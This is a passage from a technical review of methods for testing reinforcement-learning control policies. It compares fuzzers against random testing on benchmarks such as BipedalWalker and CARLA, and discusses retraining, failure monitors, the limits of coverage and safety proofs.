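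The density estimate also more than doubled the length of a campaign in every environment except CARLA, so MDPFuzz spent more time calculating densities than running the policy. Random testing took noticeably longer than expected in ACAS Xu, because generating a new starting state took more time than altering an old one.

### The tie in Lunar Lander

Mazouni and Gotlieb's map of the unsafe region in Lunar Lander shows a dense patch in one corner. This ruled out their initial suspicion that failures were evenly spread, which would leave a fuzzer no pattern to exploit. They did not determine the cause.

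Small numbers probably explain part of this result. At a failure rate of about 0.5%, 5,000 random tests find 25 failures on average, and chance typically shifts that count by about five. With medians of five campaigns, a fuzzer that was 10% better could easily look no better than random testing. Neither version uses failures as seeds, so the search can reach the dense patch of failures only through passing cases whose rewards happen to fall in that direction.

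The failures in this task have a pattern that a tester can use, as Prior Random Testing showed on another Lunar Lander policy. But a fuzzer has to discover that pattern during the campaign.

Mazouni and Gotlieb also drew t-SNE maps of the failures from all seven environments. In four of them, including Lunar Lander, the three methods' failures were spread similarly. In CARLA and Coop Navi, random testing's failures were widely scattered, while the fuzzers' failures formed clusters. The fuzzers' lead in those two environments may therefore come partly from finding similar failures repeatedly.

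### Twelve hours each: the 2026 benchmark

Kang and colleagues gave every method twelve hours, so slower methods ran fewer tests. They repeated each campaign five times and counted a failure only if their second policy succeeded from the same start. One of the five guided methods was G-Model, the diffusion-based test generator that He and colleagues had compared with CureFuzz. G-Model learns what ordinary test cases look like and generates cases that should end in unfamiliar states.

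The table gives the average number of failures, the number of tests and the share of tests that failed.

| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 of 626,885 (0.91%) | 8,026 of 444,764 (1.81%) | 157 of 2,377 (6.6%) |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 5,861 of 446,376 (1.31%) | 11,945 of 359,301 (3.32%) | 291 of 1,909 (15.2%) |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 of 86,480 (1.21%) | 1,000 of 87,379 (1.14%) | 140 of 2,217 (6.3%) |
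| G-Model | 1,210 of 247,001 (0.49%) | 1,050 of 100,906 (1.04%) | 188 of 2,380 (7.9%) |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 of 86,868 (1.21%) | 97 of 7,413 (1.32%) | 77 of 2,067 (3.8%) |
| Quality-diversity search | 5,455 of 453,012 (1.20%) | 7,330 of 131,919 (5.56%) | 195 of 2,175 (9.0%) |

MDPFuzz found the most failures in all three environments. Random testing came second in MountainCar and BipedalWalker and fourth in CARLA.

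The break-even rule explains the BipedalWalker results. MDPFuzz ran at 0.81 times the speed of random testing, so it needed 1.24 times as many failures per test to match random testing's total. It found 1.83 times as many per test and 49% more overall. Quality-diversity search found 3.07 times as many failures per test as random testing, but ran at only 0.30 times the speed. It needed 3.37 times as many per test to match the total, so it found 9% fewer failures overall.

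That narrow loss depends on the length of the campaign. Kang and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of failures against time, which is larger when a method finds its failures early. In BipedalWalker, this area was 12% larger for quality-diversity search than for random testing, even though quality-diversity search found fewer failures in total. It must have been ahead for part of the campaign before random testing overtook it. The pattern was the same in MountainCar, with a smaller gap. A tester with only a few hours might do better with quality-diversity search.

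The CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz totals need a different caveat, because both methods drop seeds aggressively and ran out of them within four hours in MountainCar and within eight in BipedalWalker. CureFuzz found exactly 1,000 failures in every BipedalWalker campaign, the same as the number of seeds it started with. It seems to have dropped each seed after one failure, in which case the total reflects that rule more than the value of curiosity. Because CureFuzz finished early in BipedalWalker, its tests took at most about 0.33 seconds each on average, less than the 0.49 seconds obtained by dividing the full twelve hours by the number of tests.

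In CARLA, only G-Model clearly beat random testing. It led by just 31 failures, but its counts varied so little between campaigns that this is more than three times the standard error. MDPFuzz led by 134 failures, less than twice the standard error for five campaigns. Its failure count had a standard deviation of about 160, or 55% of its average, and its number of tests varied by a third. Quality-diversity search led by only 38 failures, and its results varied even more. In MountainCar, MDPFuzz's 2% lead could also be due to chance.

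### Whether the winner used coverage

Kang and colleagues never state directly whether the updated MDPFuzz still calculated densities. If it did, its win would be evidence for coverage guidance and would contradict the replication. The word "updated" doesn't settle the question, because Mazouni and Gotlieb's rewritten code can run with or without the density estimate, according to its PyPI download page, *Replicate of MDPFuzz*.

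Their description suggests that they used the coverage-free version. They chose the update because the replication had found that simpler rules often beat coverage guidance. They call its guidance lightweight and sensitivity-driven, and contrast it with methods that spend a lot of time calculating coverage.

The speeds support this reading. He et al. timed the original MDPFuzz's calculations at 0.97 seconds per BipedalWalker test. At that rate, it would have completed about 40,000 tests in twelve hours, but the updated version completed 359,000. The updated version was about a fifth slower than random testing in both BipedalWalker and CARLA, although a CARLA run takes nearly 190 times as long. The extra runs that MDPFuzz needs to measure sensitivity would slow both by a similar proportion, whereas a density calculation would add a similar number of seconds to each test and so slow BipedalWalker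 much more than CARLA.

The benchmark's winner was therefore almost certainly a fuzzer guided by reward and sensitivity. The other four methods all favor novelty or diversity in some form. All four found fewer failures than random testing in both MountainCar and BipedalWalker, but two found more than random testing in CARLA.

### How varied the failures were

Kang and colleagues counted groups of similar test cases (input diversity) and groups of similar paths (output diversity) among each method's failures. Each cell lists input diversity first, and the lowest possible score is two.

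| Method | MountainCar | BipedalWalker | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 15.8 | 2.0 / 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 13.0 | 4.0 / 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 12.0 / 7.4 |
| G-Model | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 2.8 / 2.0 | 8.0 / 2.0 | 10.0 / 8.4 |
| Quality-diversity search | 2.4 / 2.0 | 2.0 / 16.4 | 4.0 / 4.2 |

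In BipedalWalker, SeqDivFuzz started the robot on varied terrain, but the resulting falls formed only two groups, compared with almost 16 for random testing. Part of the difference may come from sample size, since SeqDivFuzz had 97 failures to group and random testing had about 8,000. Kang and colleagues credit SeqDivFuzz with uncovering diverse failure behaviour, but at one point they describe its figure of 8.0 in BipedalWalker as output diversity, while their table lists it as input diversity.

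MDPFuzz stays close to promising seeds, which can limit the diversity of the failures it finds. In CARLA, it found the most failures, but they had the lowest output diversity. Over the whole benchmark, no method beat random testing by a statistically significant margin on either measure, and MDPFuzz, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz were significantly worse on output diversity.

Kang and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the starting states of the failures that different methods found, so they recommend combining methods. The recommendation may be sensible, but the lack of overlap is weak evidence for it. When test cases contain continuous values, two methods would hardly ever pick exactly the same starting state, even if they found the same fault.

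### Studies that favour guidance

He et al. reported large gains for CureFuzz over MDPFuzz in twelve-hour campaigns. CureFuzz found 658 failures in BipedalWalker to MDPFuzz's 126, and 295 to 120 for the CARLA policy trained by reinforcement learning. But they didn't test random sampling, and they used the original MDPFuzz, with its slow density calculation. In Kang et al.'s experiments, random testing alone found about 8,000 BipedalWalker failures in twelve hours. The setups weren't identical, but that is about twelve times CureFuzz's published total. The Coop Navi comparison may have another problem, because the study's code, soarsmu's *ICSE-2024 Replication Package for CUREFUZZ*, extends the original MDPFuzz repository and may have inherited its bugs.

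The best evidence for novelty guidance in the CureFuzz experiments is an ablation that removed curiosity. Without it, CureFuzz found 46 failures instead of 295 for the CARLA policy, 46 instead of 268 in ACAS Xu, and 367 instead of 658 in BipedalWalker. Curiosity clearly improved this fuzzer, but the version without it also found far fewer failures than MDPFuzz in CARLA and ACAS Xu, so curiosity may have been making up for weaknesses elsewhere in the design.

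Chu and colleagues included random testing in three of their five comparisons. DiCriTest found 172% more failures than random testing in ACAS Xu, 114% more in Coop Navi and 37% more in BipedalWalker. They ran no random baseline in CARLA, where test cases had to come from a fixed library of vehicle positions. DiCriTest's average lead of 56% over MDPFuzz depends heavily on one CARLA policy, for which the lead was 183%. Without that policy, the average is 24%.

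DiCriTest found more failures than random testing in ACAS Xu, but they were less varied. Its 973 failures fell into 135 cells of the grid, while random testing's failures, about 360 by the same paper's percentages, fell into 303. Random testing also reached more cells in Coop Navi, but DiCriTest reached more in BipedalWalker.

*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2022) also reports a result in favour of guided search. Its method, STARLA, trains a model to predict which episodes contain a failure and uses a genetic algorithm to search for more of them. It groups states with similar Q-values (the policy's estimates of future reward) to make the prediction easier. STARLA found significantly more failures than random testing in Cart Pole and MountainCar when both methods had the same number of episodes. Unlike the other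 fuzzers, it needs data from the policy's training.

Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) got a more mixed result in *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*. They repeated a study that had used reinforcement learning to generate tests for a driving system and had reported better results than random search. When they removed a confounding factor and kept the other settings the same, the advantage disappeared. They then built a new learning agent that did outperform random testing.

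### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from whether a study gives each method the same number of tests or the same amount of time. In Kang and colleagues' MountainCar experiments, four of the five guided methods had a higher share of failing tests than random testing. All four would have found more failures than random testing if each method had run the same number of tests, but in equal time only MDPFuzz did, and only slightly more.

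DiCriTest would probably lose its lead in BipedalWalker if the comparison counted computing time. If a run takes 0.1 seconds, a 37% better hit rate offsets less than 0.04 seconds of additional calculation per test. DiCriTest uses MDPFuzz's density formula, and in the replication that calculation took longer than the runs.

The choice of baseline also affects the results. A new method can beat the original MDPFuzz by a wide margin just by avoiding its density calculation. CureFuzz outperformed MDPFuzz in every environment in its own paper, but the updated MDPFuzz found more failures than CureFuzz in every environment in Kang and colleagues' benchmark.

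Kang and colleagues conclude that random testing suits simple tasks and that complex ones need guidance. MDPFuzz's results fit this conclusion. Its hit rate was 1.4 times random testing's in MountainCar, where the search varied one number, 1.8 times with 15 numbers in BipedalWalker, and 2.3 times with 63 in CARLA. For quality-diversity search, the factors were 1.3, 3.1 and 1.4, which don't rise steadily with dimension. CARLA also has much slower runs, so slow guidance adds relatively little to the total testing time there. G-Model completed only 23% as many tests as random testing in BipedalWalker but just as many in CARLA. Three environments aren't enough to separate the effect of dimension from that of run time.

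The share of random tests that fail also differs between experiments. In BipedalWalker, it was at least 11% in Chu and colleagues' version and 1.8% in Kang and colleagues' version. When failures are rarer, a guided search has more room to improve on random testing but fewer failures to learn from. At similar failure rates, the number of tests also varied widely. DiCriTest had 100,000 tests in ACAS Xu, where the failure rate was about 0.4%, while the fuzzers that tied with random testing in Lunar Lander had 5,000 tests and a rate of 0.5%.

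None of these experiments involved a policy that fails only once in a million runs. For such a policy, random testing at Kang and colleagues' BipedalWalker speed would have a 36% chance of finding a failure in twelve hours. A fuzzer could do much better if rewards fell steadily toward the unsafe region, but the gains measured at failure rates of around 1% don't show how often rewards fall this way.

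### Retraining on the failures

To repair ACAS Xu, He et al. labelled the correct actions for failures that CureFuzz had found in it, retrained the network on them and ran CureFuzz again, which found 73% fewer failures. This is encouraging, but CureFuzz supplied both the training examples and the final test, so the network may have improved only where CureFuzz tends to search.

Kang and colleagues checked for this in BipedalWalker. For each method, they retrained the policy on 10,000 recorded steps from failed runs and 90,000 from ordinary ones. They made each failure step ten times as likely to be drawn as an ordinary step, so failures supplied about half of the training examples. They then tested every retrained policy with all six methods and on a fixed set of 1,000 random test cases. The original policy had failed 1.6% of those random cases.

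| Source of the failures | Failures found by the same method | Failures found by random testing | Failure rate on the fixed set | New failures in the fixed set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | −8.1% | −8.1% | 2.6% | 2.0% |
| MDPFuzz, updated version | −19.5% | −10.7% | 1.3% | 0.9% |
| CureFuzz | 0.0% | +47.8% | 1.7% | 1.3% |
| G-Model | −14.1% | +27.6% | 1.3% | 1.1% |
| SeqDivFuzz | −11.8% | −17.5% | 1.6% | 1.4% |
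| Quality-diversity search | −41.5% | +15.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Retraining on the failures found by the quality-diversity method appeared to work best when the same method tested the result, but random testing found 15% more failures than before retraining, and MDPFuzz found 31% more. Random testing found more failures than before in three of the six retrained policies. Only retraining on SeqDivFuzz's failures reduced the number of failures found by each of the six methods, by between 2.0% and 79.5%.

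On the fixed set, retraining repaired some failures and caused others. After retraining on random testing's failures, the policy handled ten of the 16 cases it had originally failed but began to fail in 20 others, which raised the total to 26. After retraining on MDPFuzz's failures, it handled 12 of the original 16 but began to fail in nine others. A tiny change in a walking robot's actions can completely change its path, so retraining may simply change the outcomes of borderline cases in either direction.

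These figures are too rough for a reliable ranking. For the policy retrained on random failures, the twelve-hour random campaign found 8% fewer failures, while the failure rate on the fixed set rose by more than half. Both measures use random test cases, so they should have moved in the same direction. The fixed set contains so few failures that the changes in its failure rate could be due to chance. The long campaigns are more precise, but their starting counts don't match the main benchmark. For quality-diversity search, for instance, Kang and colleagues report 2,418 failures before retraining but 7,330 in the main results, and don't explain the difference.

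### Training a monitor to predict failures

Researchers can also use failures to train a monitor, a second network that predicts when the policy is about to fail. Kang and colleagues trained one monitor on the failures from each method. The training data were the last 25 steps before each fall and 25 steps from random points in successful runs, with falls making up 30% of the examples. They then tested each monitor on the failures found by all six methods.

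Accuracy ranged from 93.2% to 100%. Since 70% of the examples were normal, a monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 70%. The lowest result came from the monitor trained on failures found by random testing and tested on those found by CureFuzz. It raised almost no false alarms, so nearly all its errors were missed falls. If the test examples also contained 30% falls, it missed more than a fifth of them. The monitor trained on CureFuzz's failures was at least 95% accurate on every method's failures, but it raised false alarms on up to 5.2% of normal examples.

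The task was easier than real monitoring, because a robot may already be visibly losing its balance 25 steps before it falls. Kang and colleagues didn't measure how much earlier a monitor could give a warning. False alarms would also matter more in real use. Many monitors had a false alarm rate of about 0.24% per example. A 300-step run contains twelve stretches of 25 steps, so if errors are independent, about 2.8% of successful runs would set off an alarm. Fewer than 2% of random BipedalWalker runs end in a fall, so most alarms would be false.

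## What a high coverage figure can and cannot show

When tests cover nearly all of a policy's states and actions and none fail, five other conditions must hold before a tester can conclude that the policy is safe. The measured variables must include everything that matters for safety. States in the same cell must lead to the same outcome. The oracle must catch every danger, the simulator must match the real world, and the policy must be unable to reach the cells that stayed empty.

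### Variables missing from the measure

Suppose a tester divides a car's position and speed into cells, fills every cell on a dry road and sees no crash. On ice, the same car at the same position and speed may slide off the road, but coverage is still 100% because it doesn't include grip. The same problem arises when a tester compresses the state before counting cells. *Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* reduces each state to two numbers, so a dangerous state can share a cell with a harmless one that differs only in what the compression removed.

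The tester can measure every variable that the policy reads or that affects the next state. In a Markov decision process, this set of variables exists by definition. But each added variable multiplies the number of cells, so a tester who includes them all will usually no longer have near-total coverage.

### States that share a cell

A cell counts as covered once the tests have visited a single state in it. Tilting Young and Pugeault's walking robot by 0.0005 degrees at the start led to very different rewards, and any practical cell would contain both the tilted and untilted starting states. In a random environment, the same state can lead to success in one run and failure in another. If the policy fails in 1% of runs from a given state, a tester needs about 300 runs from that state for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

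Smaller cells help, but they require many more tests. Another option is to change the policy. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) studies controllers that take the same action throughout a cell. The outcomes can still differ, because two cars at opposite edges of a cell may enter different cells after the same action and may then receive different commands.

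### Dangers that the oracle misses

A run can end before the harm occurs. Kresse and colleagues give the example of a car approaching an obstacle too fast to brake in time. If the episode stops before the car hits it, an oracle that checks for collisions passes the run.

Longer episodes reduce this problem. A stricter oracle would also fail any run that enters a state from which a crash is unavoidable. Finding all such states exactly can take an impractical amount of computation, and no algorithm can do it in every case for sufficiently general systems that mix continuous motion with discrete switches. But a cautious approximation may be enough, such as failing every run in which the car's stopping distance exceeds the gap ahead. This would raise some false alarms, since the car might have steered around the obstacle, but it would catch the example above.

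### Errors in the simulator

*WM-Cov* (2026) proposes measures for driving tests in which a learned model generates the scenes. It warns that implausible events, or events that the simulator itself caused, can raise coverage. Its measures therefore include whether the simulator produced the conditions that the tester requested, and what share of the selected failures is valid. If 30 of 50 selected failures are valid, for example, this share is 60%.

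The opposite error is worse for a safety argument. If the simulated tyres grip better than real ones, every run may pass, leaving no failures that could reveal the mistake. A tester can compare some simulated runs with real ones and require a safety margin larger than the difference. For example, if the real car's distance to obstacles never differs from the simulated distance by more than half a metre, simulated runs that stay more than half a metre clear would also be safe on the road. But the half-metre figure comes from a limited number of real runs.

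### Cells that stayed empty

Some empty cells are physically impossible, such as those that combine full speed with a standing start. Others may just be hard to reach. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, describes the same problem in ordinary software, where a security researcher's fuzzer has exercised 60% of a program's branches after a week. The remaining 40% may be unreachable, in which case the fuzzer has covered every branch it can, or it may just need more time. *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) states that nobody can determine which is true for real-world programs by analysing the code, so testers often rely on statistical estimates.

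If the simulator can start from any state, a policy tester can start runs in the empty cells, an option most software testers lack. If the policy passes those runs too, it no longer matters whether it could have reached those cells by itself. If it fails a run, the tester still has to find out whether that starting state can occur.

### When the argument does go through

The argument becomes a proof if the tester replaces cells with distances and pass-or-fail results with margins. Let m(x) be the safety margin of the run from x, for instance the smallest gap in metres between the car and any obstacle. The run fails if m(x) is zero or less. Suppose that:

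- the margin changes by at most L per unit of state, so |m(x) − m(y)| ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for any two states
- no state lies farther than ε from a test
- every tested margin exceeds Lε.

Take any state x and its nearest test p. Then

m(x) ≥ m(p) − L · ‖x − p‖ > Lε − Lε = 0

so no state fails. Here ε is an upper limit on the dispersion of the tests. The proof removes the need to assume that neighbouring states behave alike or that untested states are unreachable. It still requires a complete list of variables, a margin that reflects every danger and an accurate simulator. If the simulated margin can be wrong by up to η, the tested margins have to exceed Lε + η.

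Suppose each state consists of two numbers between 0 and 1, ε is 0.05, and the distance between two states is the largest difference in any one number. Each test then covers a square with sides of 0.1, so a grid of 100 tests covers every state. If L is 4 metres per unit, all 100 runs must stay more than 20 centimetres from obstacles. With 15 numbers per state, the same spacing takes 10¹⁵ tests. If distance is measured in a straight line instead, a grid needs 225 tests for two numbers and about 7 × 10²³ for 15.

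Tests can be farther apart where the margins are large, because a test with margin m(p) guarantees the safety of every state closer than m(p)/L. In the earlier example, a car fails if it drifts more than a metre from the centre of its lane within 50 steps. Under the policy u = −0.6x, the car never gets farther from the centre than it started, so L is 1. A run from the centre has a margin of one metre, so it guarantees safety for every start within a metre. Under u = −0.05x, deviations grow 11.5-fold over the run, so L is 11.5 and the same test guarantees safety only for starts within 8.7 centimetres. One test is enough for each guarantee because the formula for the car's motion gives L exactly.

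### Joining exploration to sensitivity analysis

In 2008, Dang, Donzé and colleagues, in *Sensitive State-Space Exploration*, combined a coverage-guided search with calculated sensitivities to get closer to such a guarantee. Their method builds a tree of reachable states:

1. Pick a target state at random, favouring areas where a new point would make the tree more evenly spread, as measured by star discrepancy.
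2. Find the state in the tree that is nearest to the target. Apply the input that brings the system closest to the target, and add the resulting state to the tree.
3. If the new state is forbidden, report that the system is unsafe.
4. If it is only close to a forbidden state, calculate how far small changes in the start and the inputs could have moved it. If the resulting box touches the forbidden set, report that the system is "not robustly safe".
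5. Otherwise, return to step 1 until the budget runs out.

Step 4 uses a sensitivity matrix S, which contains the derivatives of the later state with respect to the starting state. If a run from x reaches ξ(x), a run from a nearby y should reach about ξ(x) + S · (y − x). The method therefore uses the stretching along one path instead of a worst-case L for the whole space.

Dang and colleagues conclude that the method won't miss a violation if every reachable state has a neighbour in the tree within ε. But only an endless search is certain to make the tree this dense, and a tester who stops earlier can't confirm that it is. The matrix formula is exact only for systems that are linear apart from a constant term. For other systems, its error grows with the square of the distance, so a strict guarantee would also need a bound on that error.

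On a linear system with 200 variables, the combined method detected a violation in about 125 steps, or two seconds. The coverage-guided search alone found none in 50,000 steps, which took nearly seven minutes. A region may therefore be reachable even if a long search never enters it. In another example, a quadrotor with an error in its rotation sensor had to keep its tilt below 0.15 radians. The estimated states around one flight path crossed this limit, so the method classified the system as not robustly safe. The quadrotor's controller was a linear formula, and none of the examples used a neural network.

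### Why neural networks make the bound hard to obtain

One way to get L is to bound each part of the closed loop separately and combine the results. The layer-by-layer bound on a policy's action sensitivity is often loose, and the looseness compounds at every step. In the lane example, drift multiplies a gap by 1.1 and the policy u = −0.6x adds at most 0.6 times the gap, so the combined bound is 1.7 per step. Over 50 steps, that allows a gap to grow by a factor of 3 × 10¹¹. The gap actually halves at every step, because the policy's correction opposes the drift. The bound is so loose because it uses only the size of the correction, not its direction.

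Measuring L in simulation, by contrast, can underestimate it. The steepest change between any two tests is only a lower limit on L, because a steeper one may lie between tests. Some systems have no finite L. A walking robot's foot may clear the edge of a stair or catch on it, so two almost identical starts can have very different margins.

A finite L can also be too large to be useful. Young and Pugeault measured an exponent at which tiny gaps grow more than 500,000-fold in 200 steps. If L were 500,000 and the margin were 1, ε would have to be below two millionths, and covering even one dimension of length 1 would take 250,000 tests.

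### Failure counts from a guided search

A fuzzer searches for failures, so the share of its tests that fail depends on the search as well as the policy. In Kang and colleagues' benchmark, this share ranged from 1.0% to 5.6% across methods for the same BipedalWalker policy. Only the 1.8% from random testing estimates the policy's failure rate. The share from a guided search can be too high because the search targets failures, or too low because it spends most of its time in areas where the policy rarely fails.

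The failures that a guided search finds may not represent the unsafe region either. *Can Search Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure Revealing* examines searches for the best trade-offs between several goals, such as getting close to a pedestrian while driving fast. It argues on theoretical grounds that such searches cover failure regions poorly, and supports this with experiments on an automated parking system and a network that classifies handwritten digits.

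Reweighting can correct a biased sample if the tester knows how likely each test case was. Let D(x) be the probability of x under the distribution of interest and q(x) the probability that the search would generate it. Each failure then counts as D(x)/q(x) instead of 1:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) · (sum of D(x)/q(x) over all failures)

Suppose 1% of driving happens in fog, but a tester runs 500 of 1,000 tests in fog. If 100 of those fail and every test in clear weather passes, the raw failure rate is 10%. Each foggy failure has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, so the estimated failure rate in actual driving is 100 × 0.02 / 1,000, or 0.2%.

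For a fuzzer, q(x) is much harder to calculate. The tester would have to multiply the probability of picking each seed by the probability that the noise turns it into x, then add the results for all the seeds in the pool. Because the pool keeps changing, the tester would also have to record its contents at every draw and allow for invalid cases that the program rejected. With small perturbations, q(x) is close to zero across large parts of the space, and no weighting can recover failures that the search had almost no chance of generating.

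Drawing one test in ten at random from D would solve the last problem and cap every weight at 10, but the tester would still need q(x). It is simpler to estimate the failure rate from a separate set of random tests and use the fuzzer only to find failures worth studying.

### Estimating what the tests have not seen

Rarely visited cells can help a tester estimate how much behaviour remains undiscovered. If n independent random tests each land in one cell, and f₁ cells contain exactly one test, the Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next test lands in a new cell is

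f₁ / n

The probability that the next random test reaches a new cell is about f₁/n, where n is the number of tests already run and f₁ is the number of cells visited exactly once. If we remove one of the n tests at random, the probability that it was the only test in its cell is f₁/n, and in that case the other n − 1 tests missed that cell. The next test is in almost the same position relative to the n tests already run. If 1,000 random tests leave 40 cells with a single visit, the estimated probability is 4%.

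Böhme applied Good–Turing estimation, which ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed, to software testing. If a failure counts as its own species, the first failure is always a new discovery, so the chance of a first failure can't exceed the chance of a new discovery. For the failure rate alone, the 3/n rule is usually more useful. After 1,000 passes it gives a bound of 0.3%, well below the 4% from Good–Turing. Good–Turing also estimates how often the policy will meet unfamiliar situations, including ones whose dangers the oracle doesn't detect.

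The formula needs a correction when one run visits many cells, as nearly every run of a control policy does. In *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2025) give the example of a program whose hundredth run enters a long, unexplored section. The number of parts visited exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, so dividing by 100 runs gives an impossible probability of 10.21. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such part. Three of the 100 runs do, which gives an estimate of 3%. On eight real programs, the typical error of this estimate was about a fifth of the original formula's.

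Both versions assume independent tests, but a fuzzer's tests depend on earlier results. Böhme's first experiments, on six programs, suggested that the estimates still worked reasonably well. Three years later, *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) reported that standard estimators greatly underestimate the risk in guided searches. As a fuzzer collects better seeds, its chance of finding a particular error rises, so early tests are a poor guide to later ones. The corrections are still rough. When Lee and Böhme tested guided fuzzing, one existing estimator was typically about 2,600 times too low, while their own was about 33 times too high. Even a perfect estimate would apply only to the fuzzer's next test and would not give the policy's risk of failure in ordinary use.

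The choice of cells also affects the result. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, estimate how much of a system's use falls into cells with too little data. In recordings from wearable motion sensors, they first treated each of 14 activities as a cell. Adding the sensor's tilt gave 44 occupied cells, and adding the intensity of movement gave 78. With an even finer division, about 95% of the estimated use fell into cells with fewer than five observations. If the cells are fine enough, every observation will be alone in its cell, and the Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next observation falls into a new cell will be 100%.

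### Whether coverage predicts failures

Most research on this question concerns image classifiers and coverage measured inside the network. Guo and colleagues list 19 empirical studies published by May 2025, and the evidence is weak or mixed. One early study found that high-coverage tests revealed many errors mainly because the test images were generated to fool the network. On natural images, it found no significant correlation between neuron coverage and errors.

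Larger test sets tend to have higher coverage and more errors, so later studies compared sets of equal size. One of these studies measured surprise coverage, which sorts inputs by how much the network's internal response differs from its responses to the training data. Surprise coverage rose with the share of images designed to cause errors, but coverage based on neuron outputs did not.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Can Coverage Criteria Guide Failure Discovery for Image Classifiers?*, tested 11 coverage measures on natural images, using six datasets and nine networks. Measures that follow paths through several neurons tracked the diversity of a test set well. Others, based on how far an input departs from the training data, helped identify images the network would get wrong. The results depended heavily on settings such as how fine the divisions were. Guo and colleagues conclude from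 this study that the earlier measures struggle to both track diversity and identify errors well.

Several other studies point the same way:

- *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared coverage with faults in 210 configurations and found that the diversity of the inputs was a better predictor.
- Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) included driving networks among their subjects and found that raising neuron coverage made it harder to generate an effective test set.
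- *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that coverage-driven generators find fewer defects than generators that follow the network's gradient.

Some measures also lack basic properties of coverage. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) found that NLC, a leading measure, can fall when tests are added and depends on the order of the tests. A tester therefore can't interpret NLC as the share of anything covered so far.

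The findings about neuron coverage probably carry over to controllers, because the networks work in the same way and Trujillo's small study of MountainCar also found no benefit from high coverage. They are weaker evidence about coverage of visited states, which has no close equivalent in a classifier. In the replication of MDPFuzz, the density rule that steers the fuzzer towards unusual states didn't help, so the better results for input diversity may not extend to fuzzers of this kind.

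Direct evidence about controllers is scarce. Guo and colleagues report that Shi, Yin and Zheng, who proposed the six state and action measures, found a negative correlation between coverage and reward. High-coverage tests may be good at finding situations the policy handles badly, or a policy that performs poorly may visit more states, which raises coverage. In Guo and colleagues' survey, 36 studies of test generators counted the errors found, but only eight, including the study of DRLFuzz, examined what coverage guidance contributed.

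### What coverage does show

Low coverage is more informative than high coverage because an empty cell shows directly that the tests never tried something. If no test combined rain with a left turn, the tester knows this even if the oracle is poor, and can either write such a test or explain why none is necessary.

Coverage can also show that two test sets differ, if both are measured with the same cells. *STADA* (2026) generates driving scenarios from a formal specification and measures what percentage of the specified kinds of scenario its tests produce. Its coverage was 47 to 74 percentage points higher than that of the alternatives. One alternative put ten times as many vehicles and other objects into the scenes but covered at most 33%, partly because a crowded road leaves little room to change lanes. Because STADA targets the specified scenarios, its higher coverage shows that it reaches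 them but does not show that it finds more failures.

A plot of coverage over time shows when a search has stopped adding coverage. STADA passed the 33% mark after 10 to 12 simulations, while the other methods levelled off. In *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, Liyanage, Lee and colleagues suggest a stopping rule for software fuzzers, such as stopping when fewer than ten new branches are found in 15 minutes. A policy tester could count new cells in the same way. A flat curve doesn't show whether the search has covered everything reachable or is stuck, so it is worth trying larger perturbations or new random seeds before stopping.

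### The contrast with formal verification

Verification checks whole sets of states instead of individual runs. The method by Kresse and colleagues encloses all permitted starting states in boxes, then calculates, step by step, larger boxes that contain every state the system can reach. If no box touches an unsafe state, the controller is safe for every permitted starting state. If one does, the method changes the controller's actions in selected cells and checks again. It repaired controllers in three simulated tasks, including cruise control and docking. The proof still depends on the model of the environment and the definition of "unsafe", and a failed proof doesn't show that the controller is dangerous, because the boxes also contain states it never reaches.

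Proof and sampling can also be combined. In *Learning Regions of Attraction for Transverse Feedback Linearization under Controller Singularities*, Malik, Tariq and Akhtar (2026) looked for the starting states from which a vehicle safely reaches its path. They proved an inner region safe and tested an outer region on samples, with a statistical bound on what those tests could miss. For a unicycle with four state variables, the two regions together covered 72% of the safe starting states found by simulation on one path and 83% on another. For a quadrotor with six state variables, they covered only 19%.
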